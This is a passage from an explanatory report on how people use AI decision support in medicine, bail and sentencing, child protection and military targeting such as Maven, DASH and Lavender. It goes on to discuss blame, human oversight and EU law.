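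*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The doctor or the system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the full case provides the answers and test results, making up plausible results for tests that the published case doesn't mention. A second model marks the diagnosis, and a third estimates the cost of the tests. MAI-DxO is one language model playing five doctors, including one who challenges the leading diagnosis and one who objects to expensive tests. On that version of the test, it matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o3 model at less than a third of the cost.

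The study scored MAI-DxO (83%) and doctors (36%) separately, so how well doctors would do with the system is unknown. A hospital can't conclude from these scores that its doctors would reach 83% with the software, or that the software would do better alone than with doctors.

The scores do show that doctors would have to be selective about overriding the system. If doctors' errors on the difficult cases were unrelated to the system's, then in 100 such cases only the system would be right in about 53 and only the doctor in about 6. A doctor who knew only that one of the two was right should side with the system, which would be right about nine times in ten. On the emergency cases, the figures would be about 42 and 9. If both tend to get the same cases wrong, which is likely, the doctor would have even fewer errors to correct.

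A doctor may add more in a hospital than in this simulation. The model that played the patient answered each question accurately and in clinical language. Real patients forget, understate and contradict themselves, and part of a doctor's skill is noticing when they do. The journal chooses instructive cases, so the test provides little evidence of how the system handles the many patients who have nothing seriously wrong. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would send such patients to specialists. These are reasons to test doctors and the system together, but they don't prove that a doctor would improve on the system.

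Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients, instead of simulated ones, will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors working independently. As EconoTimes describes the study, the doctors will still work without the system's help.

### Courts

Risk scores in American courts are mostly much simpler than medical AI. The Public Safety Assessment, which the Dane County trial tested, adds up points for nine factors, such as age and past convictions, and gives the judge a recommendation about bail. The trial's interim data cover 1,891 first arrests, and the judge saw the assessment in about half of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's decisions. Their method accounts for missing outcomes, so those can't explain the result. The algorithm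 alone generally did worse than the judge, mainly because following it would have led to unnecessary bail more often.

An earlier analysis of the same trial, by Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Weak evidence suggested that it made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men it rated as risky. The assessment performed worse than the judge, but it seldom changed the judge's decisions, so it could do little good or harm.

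Virginia began giving judges a risk score at sentencing in the early 2000s, partly to identify low-risk offenders who could stay out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* compares felony sentences before and after the change. The scores led to longer sentences for defendants with high scores and shorter ones for those with low scores. But there was no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

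Part of the reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, whom the score rates as high-risk because young people reoffend more. Many judges would say that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing, and that a sentence should reflect blame as well as risk. These overrides are mistakes only if the sole aim is to predict reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors by assuming that this was their sole aim, and so counting decisions that served judges' other aims as errors.

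Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined how well judges in a large American city did when they overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. Cases were assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could compare judges who released different shares of similar defendants and estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had chosen which cases to override at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

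The judge did better than the algorithm in Dane County, while most judges did worse than the algorithm in the other city. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two bail studies used different algorithms and measured different things. The Dane County comparison covers all of the judge's decisions, while Angelova, Dobbie and Yang examined what judges achieved by overriding the algorithm. Another court cannot infer from either result how its own judges would compare with its own algorithm.

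### Child protection

When someone reports suspected abuse, a child protection agency has to decide whether to investigate, often based on a phone call and old records. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in Colorado with reports about 4,681 children. Teams of social workers discussed every report, but saw an algorithm's risk score for only some.

Fewer children went to hospital with injuries when the team had seen the score. An early version of the paper, from 2022, reported a reduction of roughly 30%. Serious injuries are rare even among children in such reports, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Still, this is one of the few trials of a decision support system to find an effect on harm itself rather than on the accuracy of decisions.

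Surprisingly, teams with the score were no more likely to investigate the children it rated as high-risk. Notes from their discussions suggest that the score freed them to concentrate on other parts of the report. For example, a team that already knew a family had a long history with the agency might have spent its time on what the caller had seen that day. If that explanation is right, an evaluator who measured only how often teams followed the score would have wrongly concluded that it was useless.

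The trial compared teams with and without the score, and showed that the tool helped the social workers. It had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so it doesn't show whether social workers using the tool made better decisions than the algorithm would have made by itself.

### Which tasks, people and workflows gained

The Swedish screening programme and the Nairobi clinics both gave the AI a specific job. In Sweden it determined which mammograms a second radiologist would read, and in Nairobi it interrupted clinicians only when it detected a possible mistake. In the chest X-ray experiments and in Dane County, the AI gave people extra information, and they had to judge how much weight to give it. The first arrangement did better, but the settings differ in other ways too. Mammography offers hundreds of thousands of similar cases and a fairly clear outcome, which courts don't have.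 Many papers recommend dividing a task in advance into parts for the person and the AI, but Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that did so. The average result of those experiments was positive (0.22) but could easily have been due to chance.

Experience is a poor guide to who will gain from AI advice. It did not predict which radiologists benefited, and doctors with very different backgrounds improved by similar amounts in the language-model trials. How well the person does the task compared with the AI matters more. When the AI is stronger, people can expect to move towards its level. They can expect to outperform it only if they have information the AI lacks or make different mistakes.

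Some people improve on an AI's predictions. The 10% of judges who improved on the bail algorithm made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and reacted less to striking events that meant little. Radiologists benefited from a patient history that the AI had not seen. In Xu and colleagues' data, people did better than the AI on conversations in which one person was manipulating another, but worse on technical threats. In each case, people helped where they had their own source of knowledge. Asking them to review the same image or the same nine factors that the AI has already assessed is unlikely to improve decisions much.

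People vary widely in whether they override advice in the right cases. The clinicians in Cabitza and colleagues' simulations followed right advice perhaps twice as often as wrong advice, yet still rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them. Most of the bail judges did not tell right advice from wrong in this way. The Virginia judges overrode the score for a reason that had little to do with forecasting, so we can't determine whether they were right by testing accuracy.

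This suggests that an organisation should record each person's overrides and give more freedom to those whose overrides turn out well. Judging this fairly takes many overrides per person. If each case has two possible answers and one is right, someone who overrides by tossing a coin will still be right in at least seven of their first ten overrides about 17% of the time. In an office of 30 such people, about five would do this well by chance. After 100 overrides each, it is very unlikely that any of them would still be right 70% of the time. A busy radiologist might make 100 overrides in a few months, but a judge who seldom disagrees with the algorithm could need years, and will never learn how the people they detained would have behaved.

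## Results in military planning and targeting

Armed forces learn even less than courts about how their decisions turn out, because a commander who orders an air strike may never find out who was in the building. Governments also keep much of the information secret. The public evidence on military decision support therefore comes mainly from a comparison of staff numbers, a series of exercises, experiments with volunteers, and investigations of strikes that killed civilians.

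### What Maven does before a commander approves a strike

According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, the US military first worked with Google on Project Maven. Google left in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir replaced it. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines drone, radar, satellite and text feeds on one screen, while algorithms from several contractors search the images for people and vehicles.

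Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, describe what such systems do in general. At an artillery headquarters, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The software takes in images, sensor readings, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly units, and links them in one database that it keeps up to date.
2. Computer vision marks objects that look like people or vehicles.
3. The system reports likely threats and ranks them by priority.
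4. It suggests which friendly units are best able to attack each one.
5. An officer accepts, changes or rejects the suggestion.
6. The software writes the order in the right format and sends it to the unit.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons in the US campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The Decoder reports that the system included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

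A person makes the decision at the fifth step, but the first four steps determine what that person sees. An officer can reject a target on the list, but would find it much harder to notice that the software has not linked it to a report, filed in another system, that the building is now a clinic.

Detecting an object also does not establish what it is. Shabibi describes a 2019 raid by US special forces on the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third. The survivor, Barakat, told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the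 results of a second review. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection gave the commander one more thing to judge during the raid without helping to establish who was inside.

### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known result for Maven comes from the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps. The corps's first test of the system, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 20 people in the corps were doing targeting work that had required 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command (the top level of operational headquarters) had licences for it by early 2026.

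A reduction on that scale is valuable even if the estimate is several times too generous. It frees trained people for other work, and a smaller headquarters is easier to move and hide. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said the tools can shorten processes from hours or days to seconds. That matters when the target is a missile launcher that will drive away in twenty minutes. Software also doesn't get tired during a long campaign. Large human staffs have made terrible mistakes without AI. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and of a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Maven has to do better than that record, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

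But the figure measures only staff numbers, not whether the 20 people chose targets as accurately as the 2,000 did or whether fewer civilians died. The two groups also worked almost two decades apart, with different sensors and communications, so AI may not account for all of the reduction in staff.

It also leaves out what the other 1,980 people used to do. Suppose each group works an eight-hour shift and handles 500 targets. The larger group has 32 hours of staff time per target, and the smaller one has 19 minutes. Much of the 32 hours probably went on retyping coordinates and phoning colleagues, which could be cut without harm. But some of it went on people at different desks looking at the same target, and any of them might have noticed a mistake. An army needs to separate these two uses of time to know what it has saved.

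Speeding up one task can also move the bottleneck elsewhere. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that artillery units that fire faster will run out of ammunition sooner unless resupply speeds up too. Checking targets is a similar constraint, but unlike a lack of ammunition, a lack of time for checks doesn't force a halt, because staff can keep approving targets without checking them.

Higher volume can increase total harm even if the software makes fewer mistakes per target. For example, a slow process that strikes 100 targets with a 2% error rate makes two mistakes, while a fast one that strikes 1,000 with a 1% error rate makes ten. The error rate is halved, but five times as many targets are struck by mistake. Whether the fast process is better depends on what the 900 additional strikes achieve.

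The Iran war gives some reason not to treat targets per day as a measure of success. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 in the first month. Nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely done what their designers intended. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. This is a criticism of the people who set the objective, since no targeting tool was built to predict whether hitting more targets would win the war.

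### Machine-made plans in the DASH experiments

The US Air Force tested AI on military planning tasks other than targeting in a 2025 series of experiments called DASH, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In the third round, held in Las Vegas, six companies and an Air Force team provided software, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. Participants had to produce courses of action for simulated problems. Some were standard, such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged. Others were more obscure, such as investigating a strange electromagnetic signal or protecting a disabled Navy vessel, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

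Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, gives the main results.

| | AI tools | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under one minute | About 19 minutes |
| Share that were viable and tactically valid | 97% (best tool) | 48% |

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, also said that the machines were "up to 90% faster". A fall from 19 minutes to under one is a cut of about 95%, so the two statements may refer to different tools or problems.

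An earlier round went less well. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said in September 2025 that the algorithms had produced more plans than people, and far faster, but that the plans weren't necessarily completely viable. Breaking Defense describes the errors in other recent Air Force tests as subtle. Such errors are a particular problem for hurried staff, because an officer will catch a plan that sends a bomber out without enough fuel to return but may miss one that relies on an infrared sensor on a cloudy night.

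The 97% is a real advance, but it compares the best of several tools with people in general. Choosing the best tool by its test score invites the optimiser's curse. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each produces viable plans 90% of the time, and evaluators score 30 plans from each. The highest of the seven scores will average about 97% by luck alone. Neither account includes the other tools' scores or the number of plans, so we can't tell how much of the 97% is luck. Testing the winning tool again on new problems would show this.

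Ohlund gave Breaking Defense several other reasons for caution. The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and gave them an hour to solve problems involving several kinds of forces. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, including tables of missiles and jammers. People under pressure forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best software retained all of it. The organisers used unclassified stand-ins for the real figures because certifying new software for secret networks could have taken months. A staff that had worked with its own weapons for years would probably score well above 48%.

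The winning tool also had help from its developers, who reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form the software could use. Few headquarters could do that during a battle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco studied two other planning tasks, resupplying artillery and scheduling air operations, and concluded that the main obstacle in both is getting the data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. The Air Force may therefore have measured how well the software plans after people have done the hardest part of the work.

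People also had to simulate the weather by announcing delays and closed airfields. Ohlund's team observed no hallucinations (made-up or irrelevant output), but none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use in operations. Generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan.

Like Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, the experiment gives no score for people and machine together. The Air Force says that humans will make the final decisions, so the relevant score is how well an officer does when choosing among machine-made plans. If a tool is right 97% of the time and offers ten plans, there is about a 26% chance that at least one is unusable. If checking a plan takes five minutes, checking all ten takes 50, and the staff would have been quicker writing its own. If the officer checks only the most promising one, the whole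 process takes about six minutes, but any flaw the officer misses stays in the chosen plan. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Officers may well turn such drafts into better plans than they or the tool could produce alone, but the published results don't show how often they did.

"Viable" is also a modest standard, because a plan can stay within every limit on fuel, time and range and still be a poor way to achieve the commander's aim.

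### How people treat machine advice in security tasks

Some experiments have directly tested how much people rely on AI in security tasks. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving an initial answer, many participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answers.

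How people responded to the AI's advice depended on how much they knew about AI. Those with the least experience were slightly averse to the advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. People's confidence in their own judgement and the difficulty of the task also affected how they responded.

Horowitz and Kahn measured what people already knew about AI and didn't teach them anything, so their experiment can't show that a short course would be dangerous by moving soldiers from the first group to the second. People who have picked up a little about AI may differ from others in many ways. Still, the result fits the trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, whose course did not fully protect them from planted errors. A headquarters should test how its training affects reliance on AI before assuming that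 the training helps.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues ran a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a quick series of images, judged whether a target was an enemy or a civilian ally, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, so anyone who could do better than chance would have been more accurate without them. Participants still reversed their judgement in most of the cases where the robot's opinion differed from theirs.

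These participants were civilians, and no lives depended on their decisions. Serving officers may be warier. Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at US war colleges in 2023 and found that they supported adopting AI-enabled systems they did not trust, which he calls a trust paradox. But the survey measured attitudes, and reported trust is a poor guide to reliance. An officer who reports distrusting the software may still approve its suggestions when tired.

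In a future round of DASH, the Air Force could plant known flaws in some of the machine-generated plans and record how many flaws serving officers catch.

### Strikes in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026, is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison of what happens in war. Maven reached a base in Somalia used by US special forces in December 2017, and the analysis compares the two years before that month with the two years after. The last row is based on the numbers in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

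| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per 100 strikes | 39 | 52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. If the average strike had killed as many civilians as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths are due to more strikes, and about 19 to more deaths per strike.

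The second part of the increase is uncertain. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The difference between these shares could easily be chance. The average number of deaths per strike is even less certain, because a single strike on a crowded place can change it.

The rules for strikes also changed. According to The War Horse, *The New York Times* reported on 30 March 2017 that President Trump had signed a directive declaring parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The directive reportedly removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill noncombatants (The Intercept, 2020). Donald Bolduc, who commanded US special operations forces in Africa at the time, said the old standard had required more evidence before a strike, including from informants, video and intercepted communications. According to Bot Mutiny, officers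 lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

The timing suggests that the rules mattered a good deal. Amnesty International found that strikes surged in April 2017, according to Space Daily's *Civilian deaths mount as US drone strikes in Somalia escalate*. That was eight months before Maven arrived, so Maven can't have started the surge, though it could have helped sustain it, since its aims included finding more targets and speeding up strikes. Those eight months also fall in the table's "before" column, so the table compares a period of both stricter and looser rules with a period of looser rules.

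The death counts are disputed. US Africa Command told Amnesty that none of its 110 strikes since June 2017 had killed or injured a civilian. Experts told The Intercept that, under the relaxed standards, the military may have counted more dead civilians as combatants. Airwars' figures are minimum counts from reports of strikes, and the same access problem affects them in both periods.

The early software may have performed badly. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Bot Mutiny cites, puts the first models' detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10%. That may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Air Force Times reports that in later Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with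 84% for human analysts. These figures are for the algorithm and the analysts working separately, so they don't show how many false detections an analyst would have rejected. Newer models may also do much better.

The data support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but not the stronger claim that it raised the death toll. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's new focus on civilian protection, and a Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. That is possible, since better surveillance could show a commander that a family is in the house, but the company's statement gives no numbers to test.

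Airwars could use its existing data to compare April to November 2017 with the months after Maven arrived, since the looser rules applied in both periods. Measuring AI's effect properly would require comparing strikes with and without it under the same rules and command, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

### Lavender and the army's reply

Accounts conflict about what Israel's Lavender software does. Yuval Abraham's investigation *"Lavender"* (2024), for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that in the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects. Officers had checked a sample and found that the system was right about 90% of the time. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before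 approving it, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that the target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

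The officers' claims are detailed and come from several people, but outsiders can't check either their claims or the army's without the army's records. In both accounts a person approved each target, so knowing that a human was in the loop doesn't resolve the dispute without knowing what that person did in the time spent on each target.

If the officers are right, the approval step could do very little to catch errors. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 people would mean 3,700 wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male catches a woman the system has mistaken for a man, but not a man who shares a militant's name or has inherited a militant's phone. To find those errors, an officer would need the evidence behind the rating and enough time to read it.

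The officers also said that the number of suspects depended on where commanders set the cut-off. Lowering this action threshold means deciding how many innocent people it is acceptable to mark in order to miss fewer militants. That decision affects who dies far more than anything an officer can do in a 20-second review.

Logs could settle much of the dispute by showing how long each officer looked at each file, which documents they opened and how often they rejected a name. An approval rate close to 100% could mean either that the officers' checks are weak or that the list is very accurate. To tell which, a commander could add a few names that analysts already know are wrong and see whether the officers reject them.

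### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and said there were grounds to believe that the attack was a US airstrike and a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175 deaths, and most of the dead were children. The strike and its heavy death toll are well established, but almost all the information about its cause comes from unnamed officials.

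Those officials broadly agree on what happened. One told NPR that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). Sources told the *Washington Post* that an intelligence error on the target list probably caused the strike (republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to a *Los Angeles Times* report summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier and left a note, but it was missed because systems did not communicate with each other.

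In September, Bloomberg published an investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises its findings. The officials named four causes of the strike, which were flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The military had used AI for work that once took human analysts hours. Erfan's headline goes further than the officials did, because it mentions only AI. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

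AI's role in the strike is disputed. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that people were at fault (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. But these statements don't contradict Bloomberg's. People may have failed to update a record, the software may have recommended a target based on that record, and a person may then have approved the target. In that case both the people and the system failed, and asking which of them to blame makes it harder to see where a better process could have stopped the strike.

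The strike might also have happened without AI. A human planner working from the same record could have chosen the same building, and large staffs made comparable mistakes long before Maven. The case against AI is that it left less time for each target. If analysts had spent half an hour comparing each of 1,000 targets with recent images and old notes, the work would have taken 500 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 63 analysts. A team of 20 would have needed 25 hours each. A large staff would therefore have had time for a thorough check, but the small staff that is Maven's main selling point would not. Analysts could also have done much of the checking before the war, because a school stays in the same place.

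The Pentagon had also cut the staff who did this kind of work. In 2022 it had begun a civilian harm programme that called for mapping where civilians were and analysing the risks in depth before an attack. The Trump administration ended the programme in 2025, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command's own civilian harm team fell from ten people to one. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the previous year. Some of them had helped build up such protections and have reason to value them, but the claim is plausible. It also makes the effects of the cuts hard to separate from those of the software, because a commander with ten people looking for schools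 could have used the same Maven list more safely.

The Pentagon's review could settle some of this, but it remained unpublished in late October. Lawmakers had demanded its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN found that the Pentagon had also delayed a related intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). To assess AI's role, readers would need to know which records Maven used, whether the analyst's note was in its database, what the officer saw on the screen and how long the officer had to look at it.

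Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The added AI checks could help even if an AI failure contributed to the strike. Software can read every old note about 1,000 sites overnight, which no team of 20 could do, and it can flag a target whose latest image is five years old. The language model in the Nairobi clinics did similar checks, and clinicians made fewer errors with it.

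The benefit depends on where the second system gets its information. If it uses the same outdated database as the first, it will confirm the same mistake, and correlation neglect may make the officer more confident in that mistake. The second system needs recent images, maps and lists of schools and hospitals that the first did not use. Central Command could test the check by planting errors, such as a clinic recorded as a barracks, in a copy of its target database.

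## Responsibility in medicine, courts and public agencies

When a decision based on a system's advice goes wrong, the person whose name is on the form is easier to identify than the people who wrote the software, chose the threshold or set the caseload, even if one of them did more to cause the error.

Suppose software gives a low risk score to a report of child abuse, a social worker closes the report, and a week later the child is in hospital with injuries. The social worker deserves blame only if they knew enough to see the mistake, had the time and authority to decide otherwise, and could have foreseen the harm.

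### How a system can make blame unfair

A decision support system can remove any of these conditions while leaving the social worker's name on the decision.

| What fair blame requires | What went wrong | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The family's hospital records failed to load, and the screen didn't show that they were missing | The screen's designers |
| Time | The social worker had 40 reports to decide in eight hours, or 12 minutes each | The manager who set the caseload |
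| Authority | Only a supervisor could open an investigation into a low-scoring report | The head of the agency |
| Foresight | An update made the scores too low for babies, and nobody told the staff | The vendor and whoever installed the update |

If it takes 30 minutes to read a family's file properly, a social worker can read 16 files a day. A manager who assigns 40 a day has in effect decided that 24 will go unread, and the social worker decides only which ones.

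Most real cases are less clear-cut. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the hospital records were one click away and the social worker had been trained to find them. A social worker who had only 12 minutes but spent just two of them on the report also bears some blame. Several people can be at fault for the same injury, so blaming the manager does not automatically clear the social worker.

### Why the nearest person takes the blame

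Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front part of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed human error in a front-page headline. But the plant's managers had known about a clogging problem for weeks and kept the reactor running.

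Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it. Two of the three had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. A hospital leaves the same gap if it tests the accuracy of its diagnostic software but not what happens when doctors receive the advice.

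Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and press reports blamed the computer. Investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about the accidents. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned.

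Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Some of the operators also made real mistakes. Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to recover. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had failed to recognise her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's own emergency braking, but police said the safety driver had been streaming a television show. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Both the driver's inattention and a design that relied on a bored person to react in the last second were serious lapses.

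Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold people accountable, since a machine can't answer for what it does. But she objects that "human error" usually means the operator's error and seldom the designer's.

### Oversight that makes a flawed tool acceptable

Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and found that people mostly can't do the checking the policies require, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed tool. Agencies and vendors can then blame front-line staff when the tool fails. One of Green's examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says one reason oversight fails is that overseers have many cases to review on a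 tight schedule.

Weak human review can make decisions worse if it leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise reject. Suppose a town's officials wrongly refuse benefits to 60 people a year. A new tool would wrongly refuse 100, and officials reviewing its advice would catch 10 of those errors. The council would not use the tool without review, but adopts it because an official will review every case. Wrongful refusals then rise from 60 to 90 a year.

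Green proposes replacing this reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight." Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

There is still a good case for a named decision-maker. A council's approval of a tool does little for an applicant whose file contains someone else's debts. The applicant needs a person who can look at the file, admit the mistake and overrule the software. Without such a person, the agency and the vendor can keep referring the applicant to each other. A person can also consider things the tool was not built to measure, as Virginia's judges did when they were lenient with young defendants.

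Green's argument is against oversight that nobody has tested, so it doesn't rule out naming a decision-maker. An agency can do that and also plant known errors in some cases to see whether people in that job catch them. If they rarely do, naming one of them gives the applicant little protection and mainly gives the agency someone to blame.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many used for credit scoring, public benefits and policing. Developers must design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover much of what is needed to hold overseers fairly responsible,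 but they don't set a minimum time for reviewing each case.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley in *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for high-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Systems built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began.

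Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are a few exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Green regards the word "solely" as a loophole, because an organisation can add an official who approves whatever the software recommends.

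In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. According to the National Law Review's *CJEU Rules GDPR Prohibition on Automated Decision-Making Applies to Credit Scoring*, SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because each bank decided for itself whether to lend. The court ruled that producing a score counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

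The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-Making under the GDPR* explains that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Article 22's safeguards would not cover the score, and the applicant could not get an explanation from the company that calculated it. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* adds that the court read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

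The ruling concerned a company that sold scores to others, but its reasoning should worry any agency whose staff almost always follow a score. An official's signature is unlikely to be much defence if the score determines the outcome in practice. An agency that argues its officials reached the same answers independently will need records of what they checked.

### What American law leaves to the doctor and the judge

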